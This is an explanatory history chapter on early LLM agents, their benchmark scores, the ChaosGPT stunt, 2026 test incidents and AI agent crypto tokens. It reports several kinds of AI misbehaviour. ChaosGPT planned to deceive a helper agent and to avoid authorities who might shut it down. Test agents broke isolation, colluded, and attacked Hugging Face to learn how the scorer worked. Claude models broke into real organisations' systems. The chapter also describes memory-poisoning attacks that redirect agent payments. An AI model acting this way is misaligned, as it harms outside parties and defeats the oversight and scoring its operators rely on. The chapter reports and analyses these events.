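The programs also had no reliable way to determine when to stop. In BabyAGI, each finished task could lead to several new ones. If a run starts with one task and each finished task adds k more, the list contains 1 + n(k − 1) tasks after n steps. With k = 3, 101 tasks are waiting after 50 steps. Nakajima's first write-up, which GPT-4 composed from his code, lists this problem among the risks. A copy survives as *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. LangChain's version stopped after a fixed number of rounds, which limited the cost but did not establish that the work was finished.

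Even an agent that avoided all of this could still fail on long tasks, because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the run, the chance of completing n steps is p<sup>n</sup>. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would have a 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.7%, chance of completing 50 steps.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
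|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

At $14.40 per run and a 7.7% success rate, each success costs about $187 if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, not counting the work of checking which runs succeeded.

Assuming that every mistake is fatal is too harsh, since people make mistakes all day and correct most of them. If a check catches 80% of errors and the agent retries the step once, again with a 95% chance of success, reliability per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 7.7% to 55%. So even a fairly crude check helps a great deal, provided it is independent of the mistake. AutoGPT's nearest equivalent was the criticism the model wrote in the same reply as the command, and in the VueGPT example that criticism was "None". A user approving each command could act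 as the check, but continuous mode removed the approval step.

### A test with right answers

The spring's videos had no scores, but in November 2023 *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, that could score AI assistants. Its 466 questions are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks for the number of participants in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses.

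The questions come in three levels of difficulty. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, tested the program with GPT-4 as its model:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per level 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with tools a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

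AutoGPT's percentages work out to 22 correct answers out of 466, with 21 at level 1 and one at level 2. GPT-4 alone, without web access, averaged about 20. The scaffold therefore added almost nothing to the overall score, and it took as long as a person. AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone on level 2, where questions generally needed five to ten steps and more than one tool.

The third row suggests that AutoGPT did poorly partly because it lacked judgement about which tool to use. When the researchers picked up to three add-ons for each question, or a mode that could run code, GPT-4 answered about three times as many questions as AutoGPT. The comparison favours GPT-4, since AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, but it is a fair measure of how much a little human help improved the results. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the particular prompts and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4, rather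 than the idea behind it, might explain its poor result, and they recommended testing it again.

Later agents did much better on the same test. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a toolkit for building agents, lists AutoGPT at an average of 5% and the best of the systems it compares at 49%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4, at a cost of $666 for 165 questions, or about $4 each, and 64.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 74 cents each. The answers to the leaderboard's questions had been public since 2023, so some may have leaked into the models' training. But leaks can hardly explain the whole rise from 5%, because scores also varied widely among the agents on each list. The models in those tests are more than a year old and current ones are considerably stronger, so 65% is a low estimate for the agents of 2026.

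### First sign of autonomy, or a toy?

Observers in 2023 disagreed about the significance of AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Richards's project page described AutoGPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running on its own. Kahn called BabyAGI an important addition to AI, and Etzioni thought such systems could become much more powerful than language models alone and difficult to control. People who took this view cared more about the loop than the results, because a hundred lines of code had turned a program that answers questions into one that kept working, and better models would presumably make it work well.

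Sceptics judged AutoGPT by what it had completed. Xiao noted that it had collected 44,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in seven days, and attributed this to the public not understanding how the program worked. The user who had wasted $10 was disappointed but predicted that AutoGPT would be "amazing in a year or so".

The sceptics were right about the programs. AutoGPT's developers retired the original design, and the notes to *AutoGPT Classic* describe it as an unsupported experiment that "has concluded its initial research phase" and direct users to the newer AutoGPT Platform. Nakajima archived the first BabyAGI in September 2024, and the notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* warn against using its successor for real work. Popularity was a poor guide to usefulness, since AutoGPT still had 187,900 stars in November 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*.

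The enthusiasts were right that agents could work by calling tools and reading the results in a loop, but they underestimated how long success would take. Two years after AutoGPT's release, agents that still used this loop could answer most of the questions AutoGPT had failed. Xiao had expected something like this, and ended his attack on AutoGPT by calling agents a promising direction for AI.

The idea that a user could type in any goal has held up less well. In April 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that it would matter which jobs agents suited and how robust they were on the many unusual tasks the public would give them. Later that year Nakajima observed that the agent startups with revenue mostly served one type of customer with one type of problem. A narrow job is easier to sell, and it is easier to check because its owner knows what the finished work looks like. In the spring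 of 2023, however, the broadest goals drew the most attention, including that of ChaosGPT, an anonymous user's agent whose goal was to destroy humanity.

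## ChaosGPT and the destructive-goal stunts

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT appeared on GitHub, an anonymous user posted a YouTube video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It showed about 25 minutes of a modified copy of AutoGPT at work and drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* names GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, but a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *ChaosGPT* thought it was mostly GPT-4.

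### What the operator typed

The operator gave the agent the role of "Destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals, the maximum AutoGPT allowed: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The operator also switched on continuous mode, against the developers' advice.

Each goal came with an explanation, and IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* reproduces them. In the first, the AI views humans as a threat to its survival, and in the third, it "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction for its own amusement or experimentation". The prompt therefore supplied the AI's motives as well as its goals.

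### What the program did

The video listed four tools: browsing the internet, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. Futurism quotes the first plan, which was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and design ways to use the weapons in long-term planning. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear weapon the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

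Next the program started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and delegated some of the weapons research to it. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the main model then planned to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. That failed too, and the program returned to searching Google. If The Decoder is right that GPT-3.5 also ran the main loop, the same model produced both the plan to deceive the helper and the helper's peaceful reply, and only the prompts differed.

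The Twitter account's first post, at 9:21 that morning, described the Tsar Bomba and asked "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The second, 15 minutes later, called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them. The account had 19 followers when Vice looked at it.

A second video, posted publicly, showed the model ranking its goals by how achievable they were. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* quotes its reasoning that destroying humanity would take power and resources the program lacked, global dominance was "inefficient", and causing chaos would be easy but would not help with the other goals. That left manipulation. In criticizing its own plan, the model wrote that its methods should be legal, to avoid complications, and that it should not expose itself to authorities who might shut it down.

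*ChaosGPT* (2023), a post on the forum Scanalyst, reported that the account had 9,778 followers by 14 April, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That was about 500 times as many as Vice had seen a week earlier, so most of the audience arrived after the press coverage began. Harrison Dupré judged that most followers were onlookers and that far more of the replies were mocking than approving. Twitter later banned the account. A user in the OpenAI forum thread was "surprised but not-surprised", and thought a bot that published its secret reasoning was obviously a joke.

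### Who did what

The operator modified the program, chose its model and tools, turned off approvals, made the videos and decided which sessions to publish. The Scanalyst post leaves this out, stating that people defined only the name, description and goals, and that everything else was the AI running autonomously.

The idea of using social media was already in ChaosGPT's prompt. The explanation of the fourth goal had the AI controlling human emotions through "social media and other communication channels", and the plan in the second video repeats those six words exactly. Several reports nonetheless presented the turn to Twitter as the program's own strategy, worked out after the nuclear plan stalled. The model did choose the fourth goal over the other four and gave sensible reasons for doing so.

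It is also unclear who posted the tweets. None of the four listed tools was made for posting to Twitter. The operator may have added one, the program may have posted by running code, or a person may have copied the text over. On 9 April the account replied to several users at once, telling one that "my programming is flawless", but anyone with access to ChatGPT could have produced such replies. One forum user asked whether ChaosGPT was running at all, since it was only a copy of AutoGPT and would stop when somebody switched off the laptop. The videos are fair evidence that a GPT model wrote the plans and searches, but poor evidence that the program ran continuously.

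### Imitators

ChaosGPT was the only destructive agent of that spring with a following, and few copies of it left any record. The closest parallels were trials that AutoGPT users streamed on Discord. According to a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023), the most common trial task there was "make paperclips", the goal Nakajima had given BabyAGI as a joke. A commenter on the forum LessWrong jokingly proposed an alliance of "HeroGPTs" to hunt down ChaosGPTs.

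### Arguments over what it meant

Many viewers found it funny. Users of OpenAI's forum called it clickbait and compared it to Professor Chaos, a would-be supervillain in the cartoon *South Park*. One user offered a good explanation of the style. Most writing about taking over the world concerns film and cartoon villains, so a model that continues such a prompt will make the classic villain's mistakes. The title, the persona and the hashtag "#domination" suggest that the operator was performing. But the program ran whatever commands the model returned, and would have done the same for an operator who was serious.

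"This is not funny," wrote a user who posted the video on AutoGPT's Discord server. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong discussion of what programs like AutoGPT meant for AI safety, wanted the operator prosecuted and thought people should regard such attempts as something like terrorism. Another replied that existing law probably covered the dangerous cases, because someone who rolls a boulder down a hill is liable for endangering people even if it misses them. One user compared the account to "a troll bot more than a hacker," which was about right. The program posed very little danger because it had no passwords to anything important and OpenAI could have stopped it by refusing its requests.

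The stronger objection to running agents like ChaosGPT was that an operator who turns off approvals and lets a program run code is relying on the model's weakness for safety, and models improve. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* granted that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons, but called it an example of the "unilateralist's curse". The term usually refers to groups of well-meaning people in which any member can act alone, so the member most optimistic about a risky action decides for everyone. The newsletter used it more loosely to argue that once AI systems can do severe harm, a single person is enough to request it.

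With enough users, someone is likely to give an agent a destructive goal. If each user independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of N users does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is one in a million, the chance is 63% with a million users and 99.995% with ten million. Mowshowitz drew the same lesson, answering the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity with "humans are going to tell it to do that". Someone gave an agent such a goal after six days, but that is weak evidence of how many people would do so in earnest, because people who want to make a joke have good reason to choose a system they believe is harmless.

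The same video reassured sceptics. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion had predicted that the program would meander around its objective without making progress, and found its planning even worse than expected. That month, a reviewer in Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* could not find one practical task that either program did well. Agents that failed at market research were not capable of destroying humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) agreed that ChaosGPT could not plan over long periods, hack computers or spread itself, and for that reason called it "merely a warning". But these were limits of the models available in April 2023, and another commenter expected "some idiot" to build the same thing around a stronger one.

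Mowshowitz was nonetheless glad that people were building agents early. He argued that if models were going to become agents sooner or later, it was safer to start with weak ones, so that failures would happen while the failures were still small. A commenter objected that his evidence that this would happen was AutoGPT itself, and that nobody had seriously tried to stop it.

He also worried that people with good intentions might tell an agent to end world hunger or stop climate change and get a catastrophe that technically met the request. Two commenters described an AI that ends cancer by killing all life on Earth, and asked a model whether it had satisfied the user's request. The first tried GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as "technically yes". The second got four answers from ChatGPT running GPT-4, which also said the request was technically satisfied, but when he had the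 model reduce each answer to yes or no, all four came out as no. Eight answers prove little, but they suggest that models were getting better at recognising what a person meant, which would make gross misunderstanding a less likely cause of disaster, and it was not the cause of the incidents of 2026.

### 2026: real break-ins, ordinary goals

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many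 of them looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. They appear to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Nobody had given the agents a goal that mentioned Hugging Face, let alone harm to anyone. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway. An excerpt quoted on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. A helper had similarly refused ChaosGPT in 2023, which ended that line of work, but in 2026 hundreds of other agents carried on.

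The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on LessWrong wanted them to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. The broad account is still well supported, because the investigators had the agents' own messages and about 1,300 full records of their work.

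Anthropic disclosed similar events on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* counts six runs across the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. The task was again to find a flag, this time in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

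That makes the models' conduct somewhat easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents. In a September assessment that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, this contradicts the company's July explanation. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that a model recognised its target was real and stopped without prompting in only the latest of the first three incidents.

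### What a stated goal leaves out

ChaosGPT's operator gave it about the worst goal imaginable, but all it could do was run some searches, hold a failed conversation and use a Twitter account. The 2026 agents were only asked to pass a test, and the methods they found included breaking into other people's computers. A prompt usually sets the goal and leaves the means to the model, so ranking these runs by their prompts would have put the less dangerous one first. Better guides to the danger were what each agent could reach, how capable its model was, and whether anything would stop it when its task became impossible.

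Analysts quoted by Constellation Research point out that neither company's break-ins would have happened without prompting. That is true, and the prompts did tell the models to hack, whereas an agent asked to restock a shelf starts much further from a break-in. But the instructions covered only the test's targets, and the agents harmed outsiders nobody had told them to attack.

None of this makes a destructive goal harmless. The two cases differed in almost every way, including the models, the tools, the number of agents and the safeguards, which Anthropic had deliberately left off for its tests. A proper comparison would run the same model with the same tools and change only the goal. The 2023 run cannot serve as the destructive-goal half of that comparison, because its model could hardly have carried out a difficult benign goal either. An agent that can break into a company by accident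 while pursuing a test score could presumably do more damage if its operator wanted it to.

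## Agents with their own tokens, 2024–2025

ChaosGPT had a Twitter account but no money. In the autumn of 2024, Truth Terminal, another bot with a Twitter account, inspired a cryptocurrency that traders soon valued at more than a billion dollars. Over the following months, developers launched thousands of agents, each with its own tradable token, and some promised that their agent would run an investment fund. terra0's forest and Hearn's taxi had to earn money by selling timber or rides, whereas tokens let the public invest in agents that had not yet sold anything.

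### Two Claudes in conversation

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal. He was interested in how language models behave outside their usual role as helpful assistants. In March 2024 he connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus in an endless automated conversation and published the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires' *Slop World*, the fullest account of the project, explains that Ayrey's prompts steered one copy towards themes like consciousness and had the other simulate a computer, which made it act less like an assistant. The site collected about 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey estimated that a third drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism.

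In one conversation the models wrote scripture for a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that early internet pranksters used to shock people. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion, with Claude as co-author.

He then made a third model. According to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he took Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on about 500 megabytes of his conversations with Claude. He wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude forever. But a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests, and the result resembled Ayrey as a teenager on internet forums, crude and attention-seeking. Unlike the Smallville characters, whose identities were kept in searchable lists of memories, Truth Terminal had its personality in the model's parameters, so Ayrey could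 not correct it by editing a file.

### The grant and the GOAT token

Ayrey gave the model an account on X, formerly Twitter, in June 2024. Within weeks, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who had followed ChaosGPT, noticed it and posted "FREE @truth_terminal". In the public negotiation that followed, the account requested $10,000–15,000 for adjustments to the model and $20,000–30,000 for "financial security" in case somebody locked it up, according to posts quoted in Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

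The posts also proposed a future token that only people who had engaged enough with the account could buy. Users then began replying to the account in large numbers.

On 10 October 2024 an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. The name came from Truth Terminal's posts. Such tokens are called memecoins because they are named after a joke and usually offer the buyer nothing else. The creator tagged Truth Terminal, which replied, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana. It's a funny meme". The token's market value (its price multiplied by the number of tokens) rose from about $4,000 to $19 million.

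Most of the increase came after people began retelling the story inaccurately. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* recounts that an X account known for alarming posts about AI announced the following Tuesday that Andreessen had paid an AI agent to "escape into the wild" and that it had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the AI had issued the token. The price doubled by the end of the day, and GOAT's value eventually reached $1.3 billion. Ayrey had publicly corrected the error, writing that somebody else made the token and the bot endorsed it.

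### What Ayrey did and approved

Accounts of Ayrey's part in the endorsement differ. Burt Helm wrote in The Information that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* describes the posts as written by AI but approved by Ayrey, and suggests that he nudged the bot towards Andreessen as well. In posts quoted by DL News, Ayrey said that he controlled the account and watched it in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist", but had deleted only two posts, both showing the original photograph.

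Ayrey's interview with Agnew is the most informative source because it describes the procedure. A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey said he would "select branches", picking the continuations he found most striking and having the model carry on from there. So even if he never instructed the model to promote GOAT, he may have chosen, or at least let through, the posts that did.

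Traders also prompted the model by tagging the account in messages about their coins, which the software evidently passed on to it. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," Ayrey complained, adding that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. If every draft is about coins, the person choosing among them can decline to post any but has little other influence over the subject. The account once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced its interactions with crypto accounts.

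The bot's fortune depended just as much on Ayrey. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot could produce text and images but had no tool for trading or creating tokens, and Ayrey said he managed its wallet. People sent tokens to that wallet unasked, hoping for a mention. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of all GOAT. That share was worth about $1.35 million when the token's market value was $450 million, and $3.9 million at the peak.

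Headlines about the first AI millionaire were based on holdings like these. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* pointed out that Ayrey could change the code or shut the bot down at any moment, and that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person.

Ayrey took a step towards separating the bot's money from his own in January 2025, when he set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts on Truth Terminal's behalf. This is more modest than Bayern's memberless company, which removes people altogether. Ayrey also sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, a token inspired by another of its posts that reached $2.4 billion that January. The Defiant's *truth terminal* reports that the sale was private and required that the tokens be "held responsibly".

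### How a launchpad sells an agent

GOAT brought a bot and a token together more or less by accident. A launchpad makes it a standard product, letting anyone create an agent together with a tradable token. The best known is Virtuals Protocol, which has its own currency, VIRTUAL, and operates mainly on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. A launch goes through these stages:

1. The creator describes the agent and pays a fee of 100 VIRTUAL, about $150 at the price given in the documentation site Pear by Virtuals. The creator may also buy some of the new token before anyone else can.
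2. The launchpad puts the agent's tokens into a pool controlled by a smart contract. Buyers pay VIRTUAL into the pool and take tokens out, and sellers do the reverse. A formula called a bonding curve sets the price, so there is no need to find a person on the other side of each trade.
3. When the pool has collected about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to Uniswap, an exchange that also runs on smart contracts, where it trades openly.
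4. People who use the agent pay VIRTUAL for each request, and Forkast, a crypto news site, states that these payments go to the agent's own wallet.

The tokens and currency in the Uniswap pool stay locked for ten years, according to TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*. The lock prevents a common fraud in which a creator waits for buyers to pay into a pool and then empties it. It does not stop the creator from selling tokens bought at launch, which can do nearly as much harm.

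Trading carries a 1% fee. Forkast reports that the creator gets 70% during the bonding-curve stage and the protocol gets the rest. TokenRadar, citing Virtuals' white paper, reports that the protocol keeps the whole fee until graduation and the 70/30 split begins afterwards. The rules may have changed between the two accounts.

Buying an agent's token does not make someone a part-owner of the agent. A shareholder has a legal claim on the company, but a token holder has only the rights the token's creator wrote into it, and most tokens came with none.

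### The arithmetic of early buyers

The bonding curve is the part of this system that decided who made money. In a constant-product pool, the amount of VIRTUAL multiplied by the number of agent tokens always stays the same:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool starts with 6,000 VIRTUAL and 1 billion tokens, so their product, k, is 6 trillion. The creator buys first, paying 1,500 VIRTUAL. The pool now has 7,500 VIRTUAL, so its tokens must fall to 6 trillion ÷ 7,500, or 800 million. The creator receives the other 200 million, a fifth of the supply. The starting figures reproduce the example in Virtuals' documentation, where a first purchase of 2,000 VIRTUAL gets 24.8% of the tokens after the 1% fee.

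The price is x/y, the ratio of the two reserves. Since y = k/x, the price is also x²/k, so it grows with the square of the VIRTUAL in the pool. The creator's purchase increased the VIRTUAL by 25% and therefore the price by 1.25² − 1, or 56%.

Suppose the agent attracts some attention and later buyers pay in another 4,500. The creator then sells everything, and the later buyers see the price drop and sell too. The table leaves out fees.

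| Event | VIRTUAL in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price of a million tokens, in VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 6,000 | 1,000 million | 6.00 |
| Creator pays 1,500 for 200 million | 7,500 | 800 million | 9.38 |
| Later buyers pay 4,500 for 300 million | 12,000 | 500 million | 24.00 |
| Creator sells 200 million for 3,429 | 8,571 | 700 million | 12.24 |
| Later buyers sell 300 million for 2,571 | 6,000 | 1,000 million | 6.00 |

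The creator has gained 1,929 VIRTUAL, and the later buyers have lost the same amount, which is 43% of what they paid. The creator's sale alone halved the price. The pool makes no money of its own, so one holder's profit has to come from another's loss, and these numbers would be the same whether or not the agent worked.

At its peak, the token's market value was 24 × 1,000, or 24,000 VIRTUAL, but buyers had put in only 6,000, and they would have got back only that much between them if they had all tried to sell. GOAT and the other famous tokens traded in larger and more varied markets, but their market values were also the last price multiplied by every token in existence, which is much more than the holders could have collected.

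The fees are small by comparison. People traded 12,000 VIRTUAL in the example, so the 1% fee comes to about 120. Even under the more generous rule, the creator's share is 84, less than the 100 VIRTUAL it cost to create the agent. Buying first and selling to later buyers earned about 23 times as much.

If the 42,000 VIRTUAL includes only what buyers have paid in, then by graduation the reserve has grown eightfold, to 48,000, and the price has risen 64-fold. A creator who sold the same 200 million tokens just before graduation would receive about 29,500 VIRTUAL for tokens that cost 1,500, and the price would fall by 85%.

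### ElizaOS, a ready-made scaffold

A launchpad supplies the token, but developers still have to build the agent. Many used ElizaOS, a free, open-source program. Its makers presented it in *Eliza* as the first framework for building agents that worked easily with blockchains.

An appendix to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a security paper, describes how ElizaOS is organised. The developer writes a character file, which names the model to use and sets out the agent's personality and habits, much as Smallville's one-paragraph biographies did. Clients and providers bring in information from outside, such as messages on Discord or X and data from blockchains. Evaluators assess whether a message is relevant, keep track of objectives, pick out facts and store them in long-term memory. Unlike AutoGPT's users, who got one fixed list of commands, developers could add abilities by installing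 plugins, for example for a new exchange or social network.

For example, an agent might give out small prizes on Discord. A user writes that she has won Tuesday's quiz. The program assembles a prompt from the character file, her message, the wallet balance and any stored memories about the quiz. The model returns a reply and a request to send her 5 tokens. A plugin makes the payment, and an evaluator then records that she has received her prize.

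The program stores the wallet's private key separately from the prompt, so nobody can talk the model into revealing it. But the program still signs payments the model requests, and those requests depend on the prompt. If a prankster had earlier got the agent to remember that "all quiz prizes now go to this address", followed by his own address, the model might send him the next winner's tokens without the key ever being exposed. The paper is about attacks of this kind, which plant false information in an agent's context. They are especially damaging on a blockchain because no bank can cancel the payment.

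Agents on X also depended on a company that could cut them off. Eliza Labs, the firm behind the framework, later sued X for suspending its account and that of its founder, Shaw Walters. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*, the firm said X had pressed it to buy a $50,000-a-month licence.

### ai16z, a fund with an AI in charge

ElizaOS became famous through ai16z, which Walters launched on Solana in October 2024, two weeks after GOAT. The name imitated a16z, the usual abbreviation of Andreessen Horowitz, and the project's agent was called Marc AIndreessen. ai16z was meant to be a DAO in roughly the sense Buterin gave the word in 2014, with software at the centre making the decisions. The agent would choose investments, and token holders would be partners who shared in the profits. Webull's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4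 Billion*, a column by the investor Alex Carchidi, describes the selling point as an agent with its own wallet that acted without a person approving each move.

Anyone could run ElizaOS for free, and owning the ai16z token did not give anyone ownership of the code. The token and the software were easy to confuse, particularly since developers could issue more than one token for the same character. In November 2024 Eliza Labs released a new token named after its Eliza agent, and an existing token with the same name lost about 87% of its value. That figure comes from a later lawsuit against Walters, which ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises.

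### The boom and the fall

For about three months, token prices seemed only to rise. VIRTUAL rose from less than $0.05 in early autumn 2024 to about $5 in early January 2025. On 2 January, ai16z reached $2.47, giving it a market value of more than $2.6 billion.

Part of the rise was self-reinforcing. People had to buy agent tokens with VIRTUAL, so a rush to buy agents was also a rush to buy VIRTUAL, and a higher VIRTUAL price raised the dollar value of every agent token. When VIRTUAL fell, even an agent token that kept its price in VIRTUAL would have lost most of its dollar value.

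ai16z lost 39% in the eight days after its peak and 92% by March. More than 17,000 agent tokens existed by February 2025, and fewer than 100 of them had a market value above $1 million, which is about one in 170. In April, Virtuals' revenue was down to about $500 a day. If that was the whole of a 1% trading fee, people were trading only about $50,000 worth of agent tokens a day on the platform that had led the boom.

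Agent tokens still had a combined market value of $3.2 billion on 18 August 2026, according to Carchidi. VIRTUAL was 88% below its peak, at about 60 cents, but that was still about twelve times its price before the boom. Solana's own currency was 72% below its record, so a general slump in cryptocurrency accounts for some of the losses. But it can hardly account for those of ai16z, whose token had by then fallen in value from about $2.5 billion to about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*, or by a factor of about 8,000.

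### Lawsuits over who was in charge

In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York against Eliza Labs Inc., Shaw Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, AI16Z DAO and 50 unnamed people. He sued on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since 24 October 2024, and his lawyers had identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses.

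Pikabea's main allegation was that the defendants had advertised an autonomous fund while people ran it. He cited a Protos report, published six days after the launch period began, that humans were operating the agent. He also alleged that the defendants had traded on Andreessen Horowitz's reputation. The firm had asked the project to change its name, and the project became ElizaOS in January 2025.

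A further complaint concerned the replacement of the old token with a new one in late 2025, which raised the total supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Existing holders would have kept their share of the supply if they had received all the new tokens. According to Pikabea, they received 60%, or six new tokens for each old one, and the rest went to private investors, the team and entities the defendants controlled. A holder with 1% of the old supply, or 11 million tokens, would then have 66 million new ones, or 0.6%.

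Pikabea brought six claims: deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law, two similar claims under California law, negligent misrepresentation, and unjust enrichment. All six depended on what the defendants had told buyers, so none required a court to decide whether a program can manage a fund.

No court ruled on the allegations, because the parties settled. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), Walters announced in August 2026 that the project had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. He declared the token dead. He said he would start again with the software, since he owned the intellectual property, and would never attach a token to it.

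The other case, *Beckwith v. Yu*, was filed in the same court on 9 February 2026. Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian, is suing Jeffy Yu and Agustín "Tint" Cortes, the founders of a project called Zerebro. They had promoted an autonomous agent, a developer toolkit named ZerePy and a launchpad named Zentients. Beckwith alleges that none of the three ever existed in a usable form.

Beckwith also alleges that the founders acquired a large part of the token supply at no cost, traded it among wallets they controlled to make demand appear higher, and sold to the public. The creator in the bonding-curve example has to pay 1,500 VIRTUAL for a fifth of the tokens. If Beckwith is right, Yu and Cortes took no such risk. His claims, which include fraud and breach of contract, remain allegations, many of which his lawyers base on public statements and blockchain records.

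Blockchain records show that a wallet sent 10,000 tokens at noon on a certain day, but not whether an AI decided to send them. The signature on the payment is the same whether a model requested it, a programmer typed it in, or a model proposed it and a person agreed. Only the agent's logs, which are on private servers, could settle the question, so buyers of a fund "run by AI" had to trust the seller that an AI ran it, the one feature that distinguished it from other funds.

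### Financing experiments, or selling a mascot

The people who built these projects had a reasonable case, and the software is the best part of it. ElizaOS gave hobbyists a free, working scaffold with memory, social media accounts and wallets, and it has outlived its token. Pikabea's complaint lists the hundreds of contributors to the code as part of a façade of legitimacy, but their work was useful to anyone who wanted to build an agent. It is less clear that the software needed a token. AutoGPT attracted far more public interest in 2023 without one, and Walters himself now thinks the token should be kept away from the software.

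Another argument for agent tokens is that they could fund odd experiments. It is hard to imagine Truth Terminal winning a conventional research grant, and keeping any agent running for months cost money. Trading fees could in principle cover that. A token with $100,000 of trades a day would yield $1,000 in daily fees, and Virtuals' rules after graduation would give the creator $700 of it. But the income would stop when traders lost interest, however good the agent was, and most of the 17,000 tokens never had that much trading. Ayrey's best-documented backing was Andreessen's $50,000, which came three months before GOAT and required no token.

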